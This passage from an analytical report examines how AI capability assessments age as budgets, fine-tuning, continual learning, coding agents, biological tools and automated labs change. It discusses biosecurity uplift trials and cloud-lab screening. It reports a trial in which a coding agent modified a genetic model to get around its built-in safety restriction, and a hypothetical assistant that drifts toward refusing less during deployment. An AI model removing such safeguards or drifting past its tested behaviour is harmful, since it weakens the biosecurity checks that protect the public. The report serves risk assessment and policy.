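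An assessor might reasonably assume that most attackers couldn't afford a very expensive attempt. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test called MirrorCode, in which models have to recreate whole programs without seeing the original code. Many programming tests allow between $1 and $10 per task, but a single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the model worked for 19 days without help. If prices kept falling tenfold a year, the same work would cost $260 after one year and $26 after two, so an argument that relied on the high price would soon fail even if the model stayed the same.

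More computing power can raise a model's ability only so far. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, published by MIRI, an institute that studies extreme risks from AI, finds diminishing returns as models use more tokens and argues that the amount of training still limits what a model can do. The oldest model AISI tested on the 32-step attack stopped improving well before its budget ran out.

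### Fine-tuning and learning during use

Fine-tuning uses examples of a task, or a way of scoring attempts at it, to adjust the model's weights until it does better. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing power that went into GPT-4, and 0.01 percent of that is $5,000.

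The gains can be large but narrow. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned for one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his firm's agents had beaten every public hacking test within four weeks. Armadin combined further training with human expertise, and Slater did not say how much each contributed. The example still shows how quickly a small specialist firm could get past the tests that others were using to judge risk.

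In all these cases, someone decides to train the model and can decide to test it again afterwards. With *continual learning*, the model would update its own weights as it worked, using the reactions of its users, so there would be no break between training and use in which to test it again. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from a research group at Oxford University, gives the example of an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot. CodeBot passes its safety tests, then spends six months helping security researchers who have good reasons to discuss software flaws. It gradually learns more about exploiting those flaws. It may also learn that users who object to a refusal are usually legitimate, and so refuse less often. The test results no longer describe the model in use, even though nobody has attacked it or chosen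 to make it more dangerous.

Continual learning differs from the memory features that chatbots already have. If a system looks up a harmful document, its operator can delete the document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a learned pattern from a model's weights. Continual learning had not arrived at scale when the essay appeared in January 2026, so no gain has been measured for leading models. The essay's proposals include a limit on how far a model may drift from the version that testers examined, with a new test if it drifts further. These proposals depend on a good way to measure drift, which does not yet exist.

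### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models that learn from genetic or protein data instead of ordinary text. They can, for instance, predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein. Biosecurity specialists used to treat them separately from chatbots. They worried that chatbots would give novices knowledge they lacked, and that design tools would help experts do things that had not been possible.

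The separation made sense because the tools were hard to use. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) lists tasks users often had to do, including choosing the right tool, preparing its inputs, writing scripts, interpreting the output and joining several tools together. Much of this is programming, which a coding agent can do.

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, argue that the old division no longer works. Their essay, published in 2026 by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, describes three ways in which an agent can help:

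- It can run an existing tool for someone who does not know how, or run it many more times for an expert.
- It can modify a tool, including one whose developers limited its abilities for safety reasons.
- It can help build a new tool.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents and found that they could select biological tools and begin working with them. Lee and colleagues concluded that this could reduce the need for expertise, but that the agents' ability to produce designs still needed testing.

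In a small trial by Righetti and colleagues, Kamile Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no background in biology, used Claude Code to modify an openly available genetic model that had a built-in safety restriction. The work took a weekend and cost about $760. The modified model did better on data it had already seen, but its improvement on new data was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore better evidence that an outsider could do the work than that the restriction had failed. Righetti and colleagues judged the immediate risk to be low, partly because better models were already public.

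We cannot tell how much the agent helped from one person's weekend of work, because there was no comparison with someone working without it. Lukosiute could also use published code that an earlier team of experts had lacked. Her engineering experience matters too, because the agent went wrong several times and someone who knew neither biology nor AI might not have noticed.

Data may be a more lasting obstacle, especially to building new tools. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. But it was trained on a public collection of protein structures that had taken decades and about $12 billion to assemble. A coding agent reduces the cost of training. It can also gather results scattered across publications, but it cannot produce measurements that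 nobody has made. A design also has to be made and tested in a laboratory before it has any effect.

The developer of a biological tool may have published it on the assumption that only specialists could use or modify it. A coding agent from another company can undermine that assumption even if the tool is unchanged. Righetti and colleagues say that most leading developers of language models test whether their systems can give biological information or operate such tools, but do not appear to test systematically whether the systems can modify or build the tools. If so, assessments of the tool and of the agent could both miss the change in who can use or modify the tool.

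### From writing code to finding its flaws

The same process is further along in cybersecurity. Developers trained models to write and repair software because customers wanted it and because success is easy to check, usually by running the program. Looking for a security flaw takes the same skills: reading unfamiliar code, working out how it might go wrong, trying something and learning from the result. A model that could only write text had to leave the last two steps to a person. With access to the files and a command line, it can do them itself and keep trying until something works.

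CSIS gives this as a reason why dangerous abilities appeared in hacking before biology, since training favours skills that are easy to check and hacking can be done entirely on a computer. AISI reports that programming and hacking improved over the same period. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 5 percent of software tasks that take a person an hour, and they hacked at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By 2025, they could complete more than 40 percent of those tasks and had begun to solve hacking problems that normally require ten years' experience. This does not prove that better programming caused better hacking, as developers may also have trained models for security work directly. But a company that improves its model's programming should expect its hacking to improve too, even if it did not intend that.

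The same skills help defenders. In a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 fixes. But extra computing power may not help attackers and defenders equally. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) held the model fixed and found that larger budgets raised success on a set of offensive exercises, where the agent could explore for longer and recover from mistakes. Larger budgets brought no meaningful improvement on the only defensive exercise, but one exercise is too few to conclude that attackers benefit more in general.

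The tools that make these tests realistic also make them harder to contain. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which the test's isolation failed.

### AI research

In AI research, the experiments are software. A scientist decides what to try, someone writes the code, a computer runs it, and the scientist uses the results to decide what to try next. A model that is good at planning these experiments can therefore carry them out without a robot if it is paired with another program that can write the code.

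In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the model under test acted as the researcher. It described experiments in words and interpreted the results, but could not write or run experimental code. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did this for every model and human participant. The eight tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI.

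Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. They paid the experts to study the field beforehand and did not let them use AI to design experiments. They then compared models with the best human attempt on each task. If the best expert took 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reached it in 10, the model had a *compute multiplier* of 2.

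Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. So it had become possible to have the model both plan and carry out these projects, and get better results than good human researchers for about a thirtieth of the cost.

The study also tested older models, including o1, the finished version of the o1-preview model that OpenAI assessed in September 2024. It had the same capable coding agent, but its multiplier was only 0.07, meaning an expert could match its final result with about 7 percent of the computing time. It often got stuck after its first solution and made only small adjustments. Supplying the missing step did not make o1 a good researcher, because its planning was also weak. A new tool makes an old assessment obsolete only if the model was already good enough to take advantage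 of the tool.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tried to get more out of a single model by building a scaffold that made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. The model began to predict results and to state when it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 percent for 53 percent more money, which is about what they would expect from 1.4 months of progress between models. The estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no gain at all.

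The tasks were easier to manage than much real research because somebody else had chosen the problems and each task came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks that drop could be chance. Models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. An AI reviewer found no truly new component in 540 submissions by models, but it found none in the human submissions either.

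*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gives more reason to doubt that models can pick out the experiments worth running. Six models read recent papers on language technology, proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them. A separate system then tried to carry out all of them, and AI reviewers judged the results. The experiments the models ranked first were no better than the ones they had written down first. But these models had to rank their ideas before seeing any results, while those in *TasteVal* could learn from each experiment before designing the next. The two studies are compatible if the models' advantage comes mostly from fast and persistent trial and error, which software makes easier.

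### Whether good testing already covers the gains

A developer might reply that elicitation is meant to prevent this, because testers who use a good scaffold, the right tools and a generous budget will find out what the model can do, and later users will get little more out of it.

There is good evidence on the developer's side about scaffolds. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures time horizons on software tasks with two general-purpose scaffolds. Critics suspected that it was underestimating models, since companies put so much effort into their own products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's very simple scaffold. GPT-5 did no better in Codex, OpenAI's programming product, and possibly slightly worse. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code,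 its time horizon barely changed. Both products are designed for a person who checks on the work, so they may do better in normal use.

*TasteVal* supports the same conclusion. Jaffe and Sherburn tested Opus 4.8 with the work divided between a researcher and a coding agent, and also had it do a whole project alone. Its multiplier was 0.84 with the work divided and 0.80 alone, which is no real difference.

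The apparent conflict between METR's and AISI's results on budgets may be due to their different starting budgets (8 million tokens for METR and 2.5 million for AISI), models and tasks. A budget that is large enough for one model on one kind of task may be too small for another. On AISI's shorter hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Testers can deal with this by reporting how the score changes with the budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, and by saying when it was still rising at the largest budget tested.

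Many companies have given no sign of testing their models this thoroughly. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and to match it to what potential misusers could do. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed what eight companies had published about their leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described such methods, while the other five did not. Some of the five may have done this work without publishing it, but outsiders then cannot tell how much further the models' performance could have been improved.

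Even excellent elicitation is limited to the tools, data and prices of the day. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from OpenAI, explicitly depended on such conditions. METR judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessors for the dangers it considered, partly because affordances had not changed in ways that mattered for risk.

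## Laboratory automation and the step from plan to experiment

OpenAI's 2024 assessment of o1-preview relied on novices' lack of laboratory skill, but biosecurity researchers had already described how robots might undermine that assumption. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argued that language models would make laboratory robots easier to instruct, and that better robots would reduce the need for skilled manual work. Individuals and small groups might then do research on a scale that once required a large team, and large teams are hard to run in secret. The paper presented this as a longer-term prospect. By 2026 language models were directing robots in working laboratories, although people still did much of the physical work around them.

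### From order to data

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments ordered remotely through software. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes the ordering process. The customer opens an account, giving personal details, a university or company affiliation and a means of payment. The customer then describes the experiment in the provider's software, which turns the description into code for the machines. The customer can mail in samples or use materials the provider has in stock. Robots run the experiment, and the customer can often watch the data come in and change the instructions. The customer then receives the data and sometimes a physical product.

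An automated laboratory is a set of instruments and machinery that carries samples between them. The Guardian reported that at Strateos, an American provider, magnetic conveyor belts took samples to each workstation, where robot arms loaded them. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, puts each instrument on its own cart with an arm and a section of track. Staff can join the carts in different arrangements, and a control program runs many experiments on them at once.

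Much of molecular biology consists of moving tiny amounts of liquid between containers, which a liquid-handling robot can do. Its script specifies where to draw up liquid, how much to take and where to put it. The robot can repeat this thousands of times with great precision. But a basic robot works only from positions and volumes, so it will carry on if someone has put the wrong liquid in a well or if an ingredient has settled at the bottom. Somebody also has to make the solutions, load the plates and clear up afterwards.

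### A model that designs the next experiment

A language model can design a batch of experiments for an automated laboratory, where robots run them and instruments measure the results. The model then uses the measurements to design the next batch. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory in this way. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the two companies' joint paper by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives the details.

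The aim was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of cells without the living cells. The experimenter mixes DNA, an extract of broken-up bacteria and many salts, energy sources and other ingredients. The best proportions are hard to find because the ingredients affect one another. The test protein glows, so an instrument could measure how much protein each mixture had made by its brightness.

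GPT-5 chose how much of each ingredient to use. Each plate had 384 small wells, enough for 78 different mixtures in four copies each, plus controls. Before any designs reached the robots, a program rejected those the robots could not carry out, so the team asked for twice as many designs as it needed. The experiment had six main rounds.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | No examples or earlier results |
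| 2 | 32 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Extra ingredients, suggested by GPT-5 |
| 4 | 48 | Internet access, data-analysis software and the paper behind the previous record; better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | Much the same approach as in round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | Selection of designs by how well GPT-5's reasoning met experts' criteria |

These rounds tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. Further runs brought the total to about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates in six months, or roughly 200 new mixtures a day. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27 percent more protein from the same volume.

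GPT-5 did not produce all of the saving. Cell extract and DNA accounted for more than 90 percent of the cost of the previous record, and the set-up fixed both at lower amounts than that record had used. Performance improved most in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained its new tools and the record-holders' paper, but Ginkgo's staff had also just improved the DNA and the extract. Smith and colleagues took the $698 from published figures instead of running the old mixture alongside the new ones. No other method chose mixtures for the same robots, so it is hard to say how much better GPT-5 was than ordinary optimisation software.

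The result may not apply widely either. When the team used one of the new mixtures to make twelve other proteins, a standard test clearly showed six of them and a more sensitive test detected nine.

The division of labour matters more than the price in judging whether the work still needs skilled people. Ginkgo's staff wrote every robot protocol, made the cell extract, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also bought new ingredients and tested promising mixtures by hand in small tubes, the format that produced the $422 figure. Smith and colleagues describe human involvement as largely limited to preparing and moving materials. That fairly describes the daily routine but leaves out the work of building the system that made it possible. More than 40 of the paper's authors work at Ginkgo. OpenAI says that the practical side of the work still needs experienced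 operators.

GPT-5 took over most of the scientific work between batches. It analysed the data, kept a laboratory notebook and proposed over 20 new ingredients, several of which ended up in the best mixtures. After the checking program had filtered the designs, only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. On one, a unit conversion error left out nearly all of the ingredients GPT-5 was supposed to choose. The robots prepared the plate anyway, and it made no protein. A person pipetting the same plate by hand would probably have noticed the error.

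### Instructions for a robot

In the Ginkgo experiment, the model chose what to test and people programmed the robots. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI agents can do the programming. Most of the team works at SecureBio, which had also tested ChatGPT agent. In one task, an AI agent must write a script that makes a low-cost liquid-handling robot join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure in molecular biology. The agent can search the web and test the script in the manufacturer's simulator. A program then checks whether the script runs, uses the right volumes and carries out the right steps, with partial credit for each.

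For comparison, the researchers recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours and could not use AI. The nine who completed the robot task scored an average of 0.20 out of 1. Each of the eight models averaged at least 0.51, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 1 in all ten of their runs.

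The gap probably exaggerates the difference in ability. Some of the biologists made programming mistakes, and their scores varied widely. They also had no early feedback, which Liu and colleagues think would have led some of them to spend more time checking their work. More importantly, the task did not measure whether they could join the DNA, which many of them could presumably have done by hand. The result is therefore weak evidence of how models compare with biologists at the bench. It does show that someone who owns a robot no longer needs to know how to program it for a well-documented procedure.

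Liu and colleagues also ran the procedure on a real robot, using scripts from an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. A human assistant gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit, photographs of the robot's work surface, and a list of what was in each well. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the script. When the script would not load, the assistant passed on the error message word for word, and the model usually fixed the problem on the first attempt. Once the script loaded, the assistant ran it without changes. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the right DNA.

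Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30 percent. This was also a favourable case, because the kit came with test DNA for checking that the reaction works. The model did better with the real robot than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the model did not always check its work in the simulator. With the real robot, the assistant kept returning the script to the model until it loaded without errors. That required no biological judgement, and an ordinary program could have done it.

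In the two experiments, GPT-5 chose what to test and o4-mini-high programmed a robot, but neither model did both. A newer model could probably do both for standard procedures. Both experiments still needed a person to obtain the materials, prepare them and put them in the machine.

### What automation leaves to people

Hands-on skill covers several abilities, and automation has replaced some more than others. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that discussions of biological risk often confuse providing information with being able to carry out the work. According to the paper, today's agents are increasingly good at long plans and at working with robots or software in a structured setting, but they still struggle with delicate manual work, unclear physical signs and problems that could have many causes.

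Laboratory robots have made the most progress in handling samples. They can work through the night and pipette more accurately than a tired person, which removes one source of failure. But they need the right containers in the right places, and liquids vary in how they behave. Ginkgo used several dispensing machines in one experiment, partly because some ingredients were thicker than others. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, a review for the security organisation NTI based partly on interviews with 21 experts, reported that laboratory robots were not yet widespread and that even advanced laboratories typically needed physical help from a person.

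Physical feedback is harder. In the Ginkgo experiment the protein glowed, so GPT-5 received the result for each mixture as a number, but much laboratory work produces no such number. Cells may look slightly wrong, or a liquid may turn cloudy for an unexpected reason. Brockmann and colleagues note that cloud laboratories cannot replace watching an experiment in person, which allows more frequent checks and reveals mistakes earlier.

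In the first round at Ginkgo, GPT-5 found a problem in the data, but people had to fix it by working with the liquids. Results from copies of the same mixture often varied by more than 40 percent, which GPT-5 pointed out in its notebook. The staff then tested the solutions and the dispensing by hand, diluted some ingredients so that the machine could measure them more accurately, and changed others that were coming out of solution. The typical variation fell to 17 percent.

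That kind of fault differs from the ones o4-mini-high corrected. Software usually reports where the error in a script is, but when an experiment fails, it may be unclear whether the plan, the materials or the machine caused the failure. A model's success at repairing robot scripts is therefore weak evidence that it can fix an experiment that has gone wrong in the laboratory.

A robot also doesn't supply the materials for an experiment. GPT-5 proposed several enzymes to cut costs, but Ginkgo left most of them out because no company sold them. The experiment used bacterial extract and DNA that Ginkgo could make itself or order from a supplier. An individual without a laboratory would have to get these materials from someone else, and the most dangerous materials are the hardest to obtain.

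Cost also remains an obstacle, though how large depends on the kind of automation. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that contracts with Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the main American providers, start above $250,000 a year. A liquid-handling robot can cost as little as $16,000, but its owner also needs the other instruments, space for them and enough biological knowledge to deal with hardware problems. Each extra attempt costs money even when no one has to do it by hand, because it uses up ingredients and disposable plastic, which at Ginkgo cost more than staff.

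A cloud laboratory is most useful when the same procedure has to run many times. According to the forum post, automating a small, one-off experiment is probably more trouble than doing the experiment. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran 2026), the spring edition of the NTI review, reports that experts describe most cloud laboratories as "monomodular", meaning that they can automate particular procedures but cannot switch between tasks as a human researcher can. Teran concludes that laboratory automation has advanced but has not yet brought the transformation some people anticipated, and that the gap between what AI can compute and what laboratories can carry out is still a significant constraint.

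Teran counts the GPT-5 experiment among the advances and still reaches this conclusion, which seems right. The experiment tested a very large number of variations on one procedure, but it did not show that a laboratory could carry out an unfamiliar plan. Testing at that scale matters a great deal where success depends on trying many options and a machine can identify the best one, but much less where each step is different and the result needs interpreting.

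### Customers, prices and checks

Early descriptions of cloud laboratories made them sound almost as easy to use as an online shop. The Taipei Times (2022) described Emerald and Strateos as the first laboratories that in theory let anyone with a laptop and a credit card use world-class equipment. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) had reported that Transcriptic, the company that became Strateos, charged about half as much as a conventional contract research organisation, a company whose staff do experiments to order. It added that a cloud laboratory, unlike such a company, did not necessarily know what its customers were doing. If a service were that cheap, private and versatile, a lack of laboratory skill would stop very few people from running experiments.

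In *Documenting cloud labs and examining how remotely operated automated laboratories could enable bad actors* (2025), RAND identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations worldwide. The forum post argues that in 2026 most of these were internal platforms that outside scientists and start-ups could not use. It counts only a handful that sold a general service, chiefly Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo, and reports that Strateos had been moving towards installing its software at clients' own sites. Some other companies called themselves cloud laboratories but offered specialised services with less automation. The number relevant to a capability assessment is therefore well below 15, although a single provider would be enough if it accepted every order.

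Providers do not seem to accept every order. Each has its own software for describing experiments, and its staff must help new customers adapt their procedures to the available machines. According to the forum post, staff ask what the procedure is and what the customer wants to achieve. These questions are a form of scrutiny, but they arise partly because the service is hard to use, and making it easier could remove them. Ginkgo Bioworks invites scientists to submit protocols through its website and receive a price, and it plans to replace its traditional benches with robots. Teran warns that an automated laboratory loses a safety check when it no longer has trained staff who might recognise dangerous work.

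Formal checks are uneven. Brockmann and colleagues report that at least some providers screen the types of experiment that customers request. But it is unclear how far a provider can verify a customer's stated affiliation, and few warning signs distinguish legitimate research from a concealed weapons project, especially when the work is novel. Start-ups may have few people to do the checking.

Governments have traditionally relied on export controls to keep dangerous materials and equipment away from weapons programmes, but these controls suit physical shipments better than remote services. Countries disagree, for example, on whether letting a foreign customer use controlled software online counts as an export. Automated laboratories keep a full record of each experiment, which could help investigators, but in many countries a conviction requires proof that the exporter intended to break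 the rules.

Two RAND researchers, Lee and Del Castello, called for standard biosecurity measures at cloud laboratories in 2024. The forum post proposes three, modelled on the checks that some companies make on orders for DNA:

- Providers would screen both the DNA and the experimental procedure for signs of danger.
- They would verify who their customers are.
- Industry standards and laws would apply the same rules to every provider, so that a refused customer could not simply go elsewhere.

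Screening the procedure is the newest of these ideas and probably the hardest to carry out. A step that looks ordinary on its own may be worrying when combined with others, so a reviewer has to look at the whole experiment. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for several of the formats customers use to submit experiments. The prototype was made at a hackathon, a short programming event, and shows that such a tool can be built, but not that it would catch a determined attacker.

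Other proposals concern the AI system as well as the customer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that a person authorise every high-risk experiment, that physical safety devices work independently of the AI, and that developers restrict its ability to buy materials on its own. Liu and colleagues suggest giving different users different levels of access to models that can program laboratory robots. These measures would need someone to be clearly responsible, but *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) points out that it can currently be hard to say who answers for an agent's decision when the agent works across several institutions.

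Brockmann and colleagues think it is more important for governments to contact these companies directly, since many companies may not realise that export rules could apply to their work. When they wrote in 2025, the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate export controls on chemical and biological goods, had not published guidance on how companies should organise compliance.

### Who still needs skilled hands

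The premise of 2024 has weakened most for repetitive experiments that use standard steps and end in a clear measurement. Someone who has a plan for such an experiment no longer needs the skill to carry it out, provided that a well-equipped laboratory is willing to do the work. The premise has weakened little for unusual, small-scale experiments in which someone has to judge what went wrong. According to the forum post, much of the work that worries biosecurity specialists is of this second kind, and cloud laboratories are poorly suited to it. The post describes contract research organisations, where skilled people do the experiments, as a greater concern.

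Skilled laboratory workers were already for hire through those organisations when OpenAI assessed o1-preview, so the original argument had a weakness even without robots. The cost and the likelihood of awkward questions kept these workers out of a would-be attacker's reach, which means the verdict always depended partly on how suppliers behaved. Automation increases that dependence, and prices and business practices can change much faster than a beginner can learn laboratory work.

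A novice working alone still gains relatively little from laboratory automation. They would have trouble paying for a cloud laboratory or explaining the order. Brockmann and colleagues say that using one also takes laboratory experience, such as knowing how to define an experiment's aim and anticipate how it might fail. The trials that test what untrained people can do at the bench with a model's help are more relevant to this group than robot experiments are.

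A well-funded organisation has more to gain, because it can buy equipment and hire a few people to do what the machines can't. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* therefore focuses its near-term concern on particular combinations of actor and infrastructure, especially well-funded non-state groups, and on some threats to agriculture. In the chain model, such a group can raise its own chance of carrying out a plan without raising everyone else's. Brockmann and colleagues think that a state with a small research team and poor facilities could also speed up its work considerably, and that customer checks would hinder states less than other groups. They expect cloud laboratories to help only with development and testing, because using one to produce a weapon on a military scale would very probably attract attention.

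For experts who already have laboratories, automation mainly increases the number of designs they can test. Righetti and colleagues expect that if models can run experiments and learn from the data, a sophisticated actor could explore dangerous designs substantially faster. A threshold based on help for novices would not capture this change, even though the same model and robots would cause it. The Frontier Model Forum now lists agents that coordinate biological tools and laboratory automation as a possible new source of risk.

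It is uncertain how long the remaining barriers will last. In the spring of 2026, Teran suggested that laboratories running continuous cycles of design, testing and retraining could emerge within two to five years, and might remove the need for laboratory expertise to turn a design into a working biological system. For now, an assessor can reasonably count a lack of laboratory skill as an obstacle for a novice, but has much less reason to do so for an organisation that can afford the robots and the people to run them.

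## Trials of how much AI helps people do laboratory work

Most novices would have to do laboratory work with their own hands, so a model's usefulness to them depends on how much it can teach. An uplift trial measures this by comparing how well people do the same task with and without the model. In 2024 Peppin and colleagues knew of no such trial of hands-on laboratory work. Researchers have since published several, and the largest found no significant benefit. How long that finding will hold depends on why the models did not help.

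### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide whom the participants should represent. Trials of biological risk usually recruit novices, because AI developers' thresholds mostly concern novices. Random assignment then makes the groups likely to start out equally able.

A trial's result depends on the control group's resources as much as on the model. If the control group has only the internet, the trial measures how much the model adds to what people could do without AI. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower comparison. Before releasing Beam in November 2026, the company asked 20 people to plan work that could lead to a biological weapon, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a rival model. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 on the scoring scale and the Beam group 0.4. This suggests that Beam added little to the danger, although the groups were small and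 nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Because everyone had a model, the trial could not measure how much either one helped.

The researchers also have to choose a task. A written plan is quick to score but does not show whether the writer could carry it out. Bench work does, but the task has to be safe and still resemble what an attacker would do. It also has to be hard enough that few people manage it without AI, because a trial cannot detect a benefit if everyone completes the task anyway. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) call this the task's resolution in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They also suggest dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which shows where they get stuck.

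Their own pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory could not show clearly how much AI helped. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. Three people with o1 and one without it succeeded on the first attempt. In groups this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large in o1's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's total as three but describes only two successes. Experts had also helped people who got stuck, and Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy for the control group.

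They doubt that uplift trials can rely on conventional statistics, because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail how people use the model and where they go wrong. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, still tried to run a trial large enough for conventional statistics.

### The Active Site trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone first received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with models and 76 to a control group. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up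 to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

The control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not ask anyone for help. The team blocked chatbots, AI summaries in search results, email and messaging. The other group had the same internet access plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The filters these companies use to block dangerous exchanges, called safety classifiers, were off, so the result was not due to them.

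Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which procedure to follow, which materials to request and how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The five tasks were measuring out liquids, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Before the trial began, the team registered its main measure of success, which was completing the whole core sequence of growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

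The table includes everyone who joined, even the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. A ratio above 1 favours the models, and the interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Task | Succeeded with models (of 77) | Succeeded without (of 76) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
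| Measuring liquids | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Joining DNA | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

So few people completed the core sequence that the models might have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. When planning the trial, the team had assumed that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the model group would succeed, a ratio of about 2.1, so the trial did not rule out the proportional improvement it was designed to find. A trial with so few completions would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing).

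The trial is more informative about the absolute difference between the groups. The interval for that difference runs from 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better, well short of the 22 points the team had assumed. In the chain model, added risk depends on the absolute difference, so this result is reassuring about novices in these conditions. But the difference is small partly because hardly anyone could do the work in eight weeks. With more time or an easier procedure, the same proportional benefit would produce a larger absolute difference.

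People with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where they also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates for that task just missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among the 128 with good attendance, of whom 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without. This is weak evidence because the team tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

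Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* pooled the five tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no benefit at all, and five tasks are few to generalize from. The paper reasonably concludes that a large effect on the core sequence is unlikely and that there are signs of a modest effect on individual tasks.

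A real attacker would face difficulties that the trial left out. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. However, the models had no specialised biology software or connection to laboratory machines, so the trial did not test the most help AI could have given in 2025.

### Larger gains at the planning stage

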